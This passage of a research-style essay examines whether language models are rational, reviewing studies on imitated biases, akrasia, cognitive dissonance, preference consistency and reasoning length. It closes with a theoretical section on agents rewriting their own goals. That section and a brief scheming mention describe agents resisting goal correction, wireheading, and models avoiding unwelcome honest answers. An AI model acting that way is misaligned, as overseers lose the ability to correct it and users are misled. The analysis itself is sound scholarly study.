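Many of these errors look human, and one explanation is that the models learned them from human text. Suppose a riddle appears in many forum posts, and 80 per cent of the replies give the same wrong answer. Under the usual logarithmic training penalty, a model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2 has an average penalty of

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$$

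If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to the wrong one, its average penalty is about 3.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards the popular mistake, and a better imitator would make that mistake more reliably.

The same account explains why models often get famous puzzles right. People have written a great deal about the Monty Hall problem, including the correct solution, so a model that imitates them well will recommend switching. Avena and colleagues found that the latest models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported on classic tests. But a model that learns solutions this way can also repeat them where they don't apply, as in the golden sheep example.

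The clearest case of deliberate imitation is Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a Llama model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in nearly every experiment. When a participant made a mistake, Centaur had to give the same wrong answer for its prediction to be right. This would be a defect in a financial adviser, because Centaur would tend to repeat people's mistakes in its advice.

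The 2022 online essay "Simulators", by a writer known as Janus, applied this idea to language models in general. Janus called the model a simulator (meaning that it imitates, not that it works out what a physical model implies) and the characters in its text "simulacra". On this view, a model that continues a conversation between a conspiracy theorist and a doctor produces both characters and need not share the opinions of either. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described a chatbot as playing a role. The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* discusses Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to get angry with a user. The post calls this unremarkable because the model had learned from a huge number of emotional human exchanges.

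The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces biases to three sources, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. The first source is the training text. The second is the design of the network, which processes words in order and can favour some positions in a list regardless of content. The third is further training on human ratings, since the raters have biases too.

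Models also make mistakes that people usually avoid. The survey reports that earlier information in a prompt interferes with a model's recall of later updates much more than it would with a person's. In the Llama experiment, 6 of the 11 violations of transitivity came from prompts that gave the odds as a percentage and put a dollar sign before the prize, a pattern with no obvious human explanation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that many wrong answers did not match the bias the question was designed to trigger. Some responses gave sound reasoning and then a wrong answer, or flawed reasoning and then a correct one.

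### Whose mistake is it?

A fallacy in a model's answer doesn't settle whether the model reasoned irrationally. The model may be playing a character, just as an actor can play a reckless gambler without being reckless.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only a mostly rational mind can be irrational, because we can find out what someone believes only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. If a man says he carries a "fish" to keep the rain off and opens it when he goes outside, he probably means an umbrella, and we shouldn't conclude that he has strange beliefs about fish. Similarly, to commit the gambler's fallacy, someone has to understand that a coin has two sides, that the earlier tosses are over and that a bet can lose. If they understand too little of this, we have no basis for saying that they have a mistaken belief about coins.

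Judged by their answers alone, language models seem to meet this condition. A system that solves 96 per cent of standard probability exercises and almost never picks a plainly worse investment has enough order in its answers for the exceptions to stand out. But Davidson also thought that beliefs and desires must cause the behaviour they explain. He denied that typed conversation alone could show that a machine meant anything by its words, because an interpreter also needs to see how the words connect to things in the world.

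*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments that language models have no mental states. The first is that their apparently intelligent behaviour isn't robust. For example, a model may solve a puzzle but fail when the same puzzle is disguised. The second is that another cause, such as imitation, explains the behaviour better. The paper concludes that both arguments are powerful but neither is decisive.

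A belief can be irrational and one's own even if it was copied, so imitating people doesn't by itself excuse a model's mistakes. A woman who picked up the gambler's fallacy from her father still commits it when she bets. A model does have an excuse if it is only playing a part. If it writes "tails is due" in a story about a gambler, but gives heads and tails equal odds when a user asks about the coin and places its own bets accordingly, the fallacy belongs to the character. If it makes the same mistake in stories, direct answers and bets, the mistake is not confined to a role, and it is reasonable to count it as the model's own, assuming the model has beliefs at all.

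### Can a model be weak-willed?

Akrasia is a stricter test of whether irrationality belongs to an agent, because it requires the agent to have a judgement of its own to act against. Davidson gave the standard definition in an essay first published in 1970. Someone acts akratically in doing x if

1. she does x intentionally;
2. she believes that she could do y instead;
3. she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do y.

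A typical case of irrationality is a smoker who lights a cigarette while sincerely judging that she should stop. Davidson thought she does not contradict herself, because her judgement that stopping is better is relative to all her reasons, while lighting up expresses an unconditional judgement in favour of smoking. She is irrational because she does not follow the principle of doing what her reasons, taken together, support.

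In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) proposed a preliminary "Akrasia Benchmark" for language models. It has 132 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a model answers the plain question correctly, it then gets a paraphrase, the same question after about 250 tokens of filler, and a version with a "temptation", such as a claim that many people say the answer is London. Yang counts a slip when the model no longer gives its original answer.

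| Model | Still right after a paraphrase | Still right after a distraction | Still right after a temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

The ranges cover four ways of sampling each model's answers.

The results show that social pressure and trick questions can change a model's answer, but none of Davidson's conditions clearly applies. A model that answers "London" after hearing that many people say so may have changed its judgement or misread the question, whereas a weak-willed person acts against a better judgement she still holds. Yang acknowledges that the method is coarse-grained and "way too simplistic".

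Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming was the best course of action, all things considered, and all 11 rejected it. Four of them were from an OpenAI and Apollo Research study that had observed scheming-like behaviour in controlled tests. This is closer to akrasia, but a person can reject lying in general and still judge that one particular lie is for the best. A better test would be to ask the model, in the situation itself, which available action is best all things considered, check that it can carry out that action, and then let it act without new information.

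### Essays about Putin

The most disputed evidence comes from an experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Psychologists have found that people who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often shift towards the view they argued for. The shift is small or absent if someone orders them to write the essay.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted this procedure for GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. The ratings moved strongly towards the essay's view of Putin. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the model rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points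 higher after a positive essay than after a negative one.

In a second study with 900 runs, the researchers either demanded a particular essay or told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
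| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, about a third larger. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, Claude 3.5, did not explain the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o shows a "functional analog" of a human self, but left open how closely its workings resemble those of people.

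Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, but the model wrote the essay in some runs and the user supplied it in others. The ratings shifted towards the essay in both cases, so the shift did not depend on the model having written something that conflicted with its views. Cummins and colleagues attribute it to the model's general sensitivity to the text in its context.

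This is a strong objection to the first study, but Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice in their experiments, so the experiments do not explain the second study's results. They point out that small changes in wording often have large effects on models, and the two sets of instructions did differ in more than the offer of a choice. Wording is a plausible explanation, though they did not test it here. They also argue that any effect in a language model can be explained by its context window (the text it can take into account). That is true, but an effect explained this way can still be a bias, just as human biases are still biases even though they can all presumably be explained by neurons.

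The original researchers say in *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also offer new data that they believe refute the criticism. A fairer test of both views would separately vary who chose the essay and who wrote it, and would use many different wordings of the instructions.

Whatever caused the shift, it looks like a failure of theoretical rationality if the ratings express beliefs, because the model learned nothing about Putin by writing an essay from what it already knew. But GPT-4o also shifted strongly when it had no choice, which people usually don't. Its weights did not change during the conversation, and a new conversation would start without the essay, so the "attitude change" may be only a temporary effect of the text.

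### When "irrational" is the wrong word

Anthropologists faced a similar problem when they studied unfamiliar societies. In the 1930s, E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed on the people sitting under it. They knew that termites had eaten the supports. They used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell while those people were under it. The belief makes more sense once one knows which question it was meant to answer, although one can still think it false.

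In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) take methods that social scientists developed for apparently irrational behaviour and apply them to language models. They favour a pragmatic and pluralist approach, in which no single style of explanation has to fit everything a system does. They argue that this helps identify when it is appropriate to regard behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

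Explanations of a model's mistakes can be judged by whether they predict the next mistake and suggest a remedy. If a model changes its choice of investment because the options have moved, an account of its reasons is not much help. It would be more useful for an engineer to look at how the network processes position, and a user could ask the question several times with the options in different orders. Reasons are more helpful in explaining why a model tells a contestant to switch doors. It has apparently mistaken the puzzle for the ordinary Monty Hall problem, which suggests that it would make the same mistake with other puzzles that look familiar. A teacher would explain a student's wrong answer the same way, and would correct both the student and the model by pointing out that the host cannot recognise the golden sheep.

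## Do larger models and longer reasoning make AI systems more rational?

Developers usually try to improve language models overall rather than correct one mistake at a time. They build larger models, or they train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Both methods have raised scores in mathematics and programming, but their effect on rationality depends on which kind of rationality is measured. More capable models rank their options more consistently. But there is little evidence that longer reasoning protects a model from misleading wording, and a larger model may still give different answers when asked the same hard question again.

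### Putting a number on a parrot

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible events. The 500 events included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose each event.

If an agent's preferences are complete and never run in a circle, someone can give every event a utility so that the agent always prefers the event with the higher one. A model's answers vary from run to run, so Mazeika and colleagues let each utility vary too, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

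$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1 and a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If the choices are full of circles, no set of numbers will fit them well.

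The fit improved steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences, or cycles, became rarer and made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triplets in the largest models. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average utility of individual Democratic candidates winning. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more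 than 60 per cent of the time.

One result suggests that larger models are less rational in one respect, how they value delayed rewards. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose a hyperbolic agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, because the later sum is worth only 1,500/1.6, or about $938. But if both payments are two years further off, they are worth about $294 and $375, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. After the two years have passed, it switches to the $1,000, although it has learned nothing new. People discount the future in a similar way, and economists usually regard such reversals as inconsistent. An exponential curve,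 which takes off the same percentage each month, never produces them.

Consistent preferences can also be objectionable. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Making the model do the work

Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they would prefer, but the models never had to live with the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, mostly real ones from the website Quora, picked the one it would rather answer and then answered it. Each model made 900 such choices. In another, it made 720 choices between work assignments from GDPval, a collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and began the one it had picked. (The researchers stopped it after 300 tokens to save money, but the model did not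 know that this would happen.)

On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have cycles less often. The correlation was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no linear relationship. More capable models also had stronger preferences in both experiments.

The evidence for the trend in cycles was weaker for the work assignments, because some models' choices depended heavily on which task came first. Between two tasks it otherwise preferred equally, Llama 3.3 70B was 257 times as likely to pick the first as the second. The order of each pair was random, so a model that always picked the first task would in effect be choosing at random, and a quarter of its triplets would be cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. On the work assignments,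 it was −0.25 across the 13 remaining models, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. They are right about that, since knowing the cause doesn't help a user who gets a worse recommendation because of the order of a list. But the two sets of figures measure different things. A model could have a clear ranking of tasks and a separate habit of picking the first one listed, and a better model might lack the habit but have the same ranking. Like the researchers who tested Llama models on gambles, Mazeika and colleagues pooled both orders, so their very low rate of cycles does not show that a model would choose consistently when it sees each pair once.

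The models that reasoned before answering, either always or selectively, had much less position bias. With their average bias, a model choosing between two equally attractive work assignments would pick the one in the favoured position about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the other models. This is some evidence that reasoning helps, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may let a model consider both options more fully. But the reasoning models were also generally newer and more capable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

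Making the model perform the task is better than asking it what it would like, although nobody knows whether a tedious task burdens a model. Wang and colleagues found that models behaved as if it does. The researchers offered them a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones of the same length, and the gap was larger for more capable models. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A consistent preference for shorter jobs doesn't help a user who needs all 40 temperatures converted.

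### Do the choices fit the model's own beliefs?

Besides a consistent ranking, practical rationality requires an agent to act on what it believes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simplified medical cases. For each patient, a model gave the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals would best explain all of the model's decisions.

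Suppose that these costs are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If the model thinks that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of being ill, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } 0.7 \times 1 = 0.7 \qquad \text{rule out: } 0.3 \times 4 = 1.2 \qquad \text{defer: } 0.5$$

so it should defer. If it diagnoses the disease instead, the decision doesn't fit its own beliefs and aims. The table shows how often the models' decisions did fit. It covers GPT-5 at two settings for how much it reasons, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1.

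| Model | Case details only | With the model's own probability added | Using the costs the model says it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 87% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 100% | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 85% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 95% | 41% |

Yamin and colleagues describe this as substantial but imperfect consistency, and Wang and colleagues call it only moderate. The first column may overstate the models' consistency, because some models deferred nearly every time in some of the medical settings, and a model that always defers fits perfectly if one assumes that deferring carries almost no penalty for it.

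The second column is more revealing because it shows what happened when the researchers put a model's own probability estimate into the prompt. This should not affect its decisions, just as a doctor who has already judged a patient's risk to be 30 per cent should not decide differently because someone writes "30 per cent" on the chart. But the model's decisions changed so much that they implied a higher cost for deferral. They also became more consistent with one another. Perhaps, when the prompt contains no probability, the models seldom work one out before deciding.

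More reasoning helped GPT-5 in some ways. At high reasoning, its decisions were perfectly consistent when it had a probability to work from, and it described less inaccurately how it weighed different errors. It also better followed instructions on how to weigh them. When Yamin and colleagues gave it such instructions, its decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of the settings, compared with 25 per cent at minimal reasoning. But when it had only the case details, its decisions were less consistent at high reasoning than at minimal reasoning.

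### Thinking longer about the wrong number

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive judgement and expect careful thought to correct them. If a model's written reasoning works like careful thought, its biases should shrink as it reasons for longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this prediction in 12,350 runs across seven models from four families.

The test had 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with an irrelevant addition, such as a number that might sway an estimate (an anchor). The model answered by choosing a point on a scale. Kraishan's bias score is the average shift between the two versions divided by the scale's range, and it is positive if the model shifted in the direction people usually do. If the average answer on an 11-point scale rises from 4 to 6 when the prompt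 contains a high anchor, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a version or close relative that did not reason. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families. Their shifts were larger by 0.031 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the difference could be due to chance. If reasoning greatly reduced bias on questions like these, the study would probably have detected it. The lower end of the interval is a reduction of 0.01, which is only about 4 per cent of the typical shift in the models that did not reason, about a quarter of the scale.

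The bias also did not reliably shrink with more reasoning, but this part of the study is weaker because most of the models didn't reason for as long as they were told to. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 0, 437, 575 and 620 tokens at those limits, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model did not follow the limits and averaged more than 1,000 tokens even when Kraishan asked for none. Only the Claude model's reasoning varied much with the limit, and it averaged just a few hundred tokens even at the highest setting, so the results are not evidence about a model that works on a decision for an hour.

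Anchors pulled all seven models the way they pull people, with an average score of 0.163. Surprisingly, framing a choice as a gain or a loss moved the models the opposite way from people, with an average of −0.336, about twice the size of the anchoring effect. A model that overcorrects in this way is still letting irrelevant wording change its answer, and a tester who looked only for the human error would miss it. Three other biases also leaned away from the human direction in every model, though five scenarios per bias were too few to confirm this. Loss aversion was the largest of the three, and Kraishan suggests that an agent that maximised the expected payoff would score the same way on those scenarios, so part of what the test counts as bias may be good sense.

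Kraishan tested a simple remedy for anchoring, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested for it, but the average fall was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

These results are consistent with the finding that capable models rarely have cyclic preferences. Suppose a model ranks three treatments in the order A, B, C when the prompt gives survival rates, and C, B, A when it gives the equivalent death rates. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so the model would pass a transitivity test that used only one description. But it would recommend A to one patient and C to another in the same position if their prompts described the rates differently.

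### Failing differently each time

Another sign of trouble is a model that gives different answers when nothing in the question has changed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models mostly repeat the same mistake or make a different one each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

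Bias here means how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it approaches 1 if individual runs go wrong but their average is close to right.

Take a single programming test that a model either passes, which counts as 1, or fails, which counts as 0. If the model passes in nine runs out of ten, its average is 0.9. That is 0.1 short of the target, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is

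$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09$$

The total error is 0.10, and nine tenths of it is variance.

| Runs passed out of 10 | Bias squared | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

On one pass/fail test, then, error-incoherence is the share of runs that the model passes, as long as it fails at least once. A very accurate model scores close to 1, and one that always fails scores 0. Over several tests, the measure also depends on how the failures are spread. A model that passes half its runs across two tests scores 0 if it always passes one and always fails the other, but 0.5 if it passes each half the time.

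Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version for SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, and a logarithmic version for multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They also used questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones, but the relation between error-incoherence and reasoning length was nearly the same for all of them.

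Model size had mixed effects. On the easiest general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell as the Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors on the hard questions, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The table shows how this can happen. A model that goes from passing one attempt in ten to six in ten cuts its error by more than half, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.6. It is more reliable but less predictable, because it used to fail almost every time.

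Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks trained to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks headed for the right point more accurately on average, but the consistency of their individual attempts did not improve as quickly.

### Is "incoherent" the right word?

Critics objected that most people take "incoherent" to mean having muddled reasoning or conflicting aims, which the paper does not measure. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that fails a test only once in 1,000 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.999.

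This objection is correct. Two different answers to the same factual question conflict, so variance is a sign of incoherence in the philosophers' sense as well. But then the right measure is the variance itself, not its share of the error. The model that passes nine runs in ten has the same variance as the model that passes one in ten, so it should not count as more confused.

Hägele and colleagues accepted that their wording had caused confusion. In a revised summary, they use the term "error incoherence" in much of the text and describe the relationship between error incoherence and a model's intelligence as inconsistent. One of them also agreed that some of the original writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. They still consider the finding about long tasks their most robust, and see it as some evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the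 steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

A different criticism is that the apparent effect of reasoning length might really be an effect of difficulty, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues had anticipated this. For each question, they divided a model's runs into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence.

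That comparison holds the difficulty of the question fixed, but one critic suggested another explanation. A short argument might make only one answer to a question plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering it. The researchers also did not control which runs were long. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong may both write more and reach an unusual answer, in which case the length would not be the cause of that answer.

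The researchers came closest to testing the cause when they raised the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So telling a model to think for longer does not seem to make its errors more erratic, even though an unusually long run is a warning sign. However, Kraishan's experiment showed that a larger budget does not always produce more reasoning.

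Users can reduce the variance without a better model by averaging several runs. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, while the bias stays the same. Averaging nine runs would cut the variance in the first row of the table from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging works for answering questions but not for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

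### Which kinds of rationality improve

The strongest evidence of improvement concerns the consistency of preferences. Two studies with different methods found that more capable models have fewer cycles in their preferences, and Wang and colleagues found similar correlations when they replaced their measure of capability with six others. This does not show that size is the cause, because the more capable models usually also had different training and more computing power, either of which could have made their choices more consistent.

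The evidence that reasoning helps a model combine a belief with an aim is weaker. GPT-5 did this perfectly in the medical cases, but only after the prompt supplied the belief as a number. A practical lesson is to ask a model for its probabilities first, then include them in the prompt when asking for a decision.

Kraishan's results do not suggest, however, that a few hundred or a few thousand tokens of reasoning make models more resistant to irrelevant wording. This makes some sense, because a model can reason carefully from an anchor without checking whether the anchor is relevant. In mathematics and programming, wrong answers often fail a check, and developers can train a model on the results. Anchoring errors are harder to spot, because an estimate that an anchor has raised by a tenth of the scale usually looks as reasonable as one made without the anchor.

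Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies. Mazeika and colleagues published their results in February 2025, and Hägele and colleagues tested frontier models from that summer. Kraishan's panel included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was small even at release. Only Wang and colleagues tested models from 2026, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they did not measure framing or anchoring. The trend towards more consistent preferences may well have continued in the systems of autumn 2026. There is no such trend for the effect of long reasoning on bias, so someone would have to repeat the test with models that can reason for hours and record how long they reasoned.

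## Could a rational machine make itself irrational?

Even if AI systems keep getting more consistent, they might not stay rational. An agent that maximises expected utility could work out that it would do better by becoming irrational. It could also damage its own reasoning by accident when it rewrites its program, or its developers could damage it through training.

### A drug against robbers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case of deliberate irrationality from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber says he will start shooting the man's children unless he gets the gold in five minutes, and the police are fifteen minutes away. The robber may kill the whole family even if the man gives in, to stop them describing his car, but if the man refuses, he may shoot one child to prove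 that he is serious.

The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He soon tells the robber that he loves his children, and so asks him to kill them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee.

To put illustrative numbers on this, let giving in have an expected cost of 100, counting both the gold and the danger, and let refusing while sane cost more than that. Once the man has taken the drug, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone suffers a harm of 1,000, perhaps because he attacks his own family. The expected cost is

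$$0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 50$$

so he should take the drug. He should give in instead if the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. The drug also has to be visible, since a robber who did not know about it would carry on making threats.

Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The man is rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

The nearest equivalent for a machine is a program that people can read. Suppose the owners of a delivery robot publish its code, which shows that it ignores all threats. Thieves who have read the code gain nothing by threatening to smash the robot. But if a thief who hasn't read the code threatens it, the robot will let him destroy it rather than hand over a cheap parcel.

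### Intending to drink poison

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows how hard it can be to make a similar change without a drug like the one Parfit's man had. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she intends to drink it, and if she does, the money will reach her account hours before she is due to drink. She is free to change her mind after that.

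The money is harder to get than it looks. By the afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. She knows this now, so she expects not to drink it, and someone who expects not to drink it doesn't intend to. The contract rules out tricks such as seeing a hypnotist or hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will, because an intention depends on reasons for the act itself, much as a belief depends on evidence. In his toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin, whether or not she later drinks it, so she has a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the model suggests an irrational action, so it is no use to a rational player.

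A machine that could edit its own program would find this easier. It could add an instruction to drink the toxin and remove its ability to reconsider, and the scanner would then detect something very like an intention. If the money is worth 1,000 to the machine and the illness costs 1, it ends up 999 better off, although it had no reason to drink when the time came. (The billionaire would presumably forbid this too.)

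### Gauthier and Parfit on useful dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier would say that the machine's drinking was rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would be better for the agent. People can partly tell what dispositions others have, so nobody makes agreements with those who are disposed to break promises whenever it benefits them. Trustworthy people do better overall, and Gauthier infers that it is rational for them to act on their trustworthiness.

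In Parfit's main counterexample, two people live on a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up with a bomb. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. In a careless moment, the bomber threatens to set off the bomb unless the former slave gives him a coconut. The former slave knows that the bomber always carries out his threats, but on Gauthier's original view, it is still rational for him to keep the coconut and die.

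Gauthier accepted this at first, but later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, he should still refuse. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting, but then he could no longer defend keeping a promise that someone could gain by secretly breaking.

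Gauthier argued that the man's mad behaviour during the robbery is useful, because it convinces the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit replied that the robber might have seen the man take the drug and know what it does. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he achieves nothing, but Gauthier has to call the act rational because it results from a useful state.

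Gauthier's best argument is that we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. But the man's plan requires only that he be in the drugged state. The burning is an unwelcome side effect, so Parfit seems to be right. Bounded optimality similarly separates whether a program is good from whether each of its actions is, since the best program for a chess computer may still play some bad moves. So a robot that lets a thief smash it over a cheap parcel makes a bad decision, even if its owners were right to make it ignore threats.

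### When would an agent rewrite its own goals?

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it values the future.

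In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that always returns 1. They distinguish three ways the agent could decide whether to do this.

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
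- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its altered self would play.

Agents of this kind usually discount the future, so a reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of the same reward now. If γ is 0.9, a steady reward of r per step has a total value of r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 per step by playing good chess, but would receive only 0.1 if it no longer cared about winning. The table shows how each agent would value the two options.

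| Agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal and stops caring about chess. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of it will also choose perfectly in the situations it reaches. The agent may still make harmless changes to itself, such as one that speeds up its calculations.

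This result is consistent with Parfit's example, because the proof assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has rewritten itself. The robber breaks this assumption by reacting to the drug. A realistic agent whose code other people can read might therefore have good reason to make itself ignore threats.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, which avoids the problem Löb's theorem raises about trusting a successor. A realistic agent can also cause problems for its designers. It will resist attempts to correct its goal if they gave it the wrong one. If they made it explore at random, it may remove that behavior because exploring lowers its expected utility, and it could end up as stuck as an agent with a dogmatic prior.

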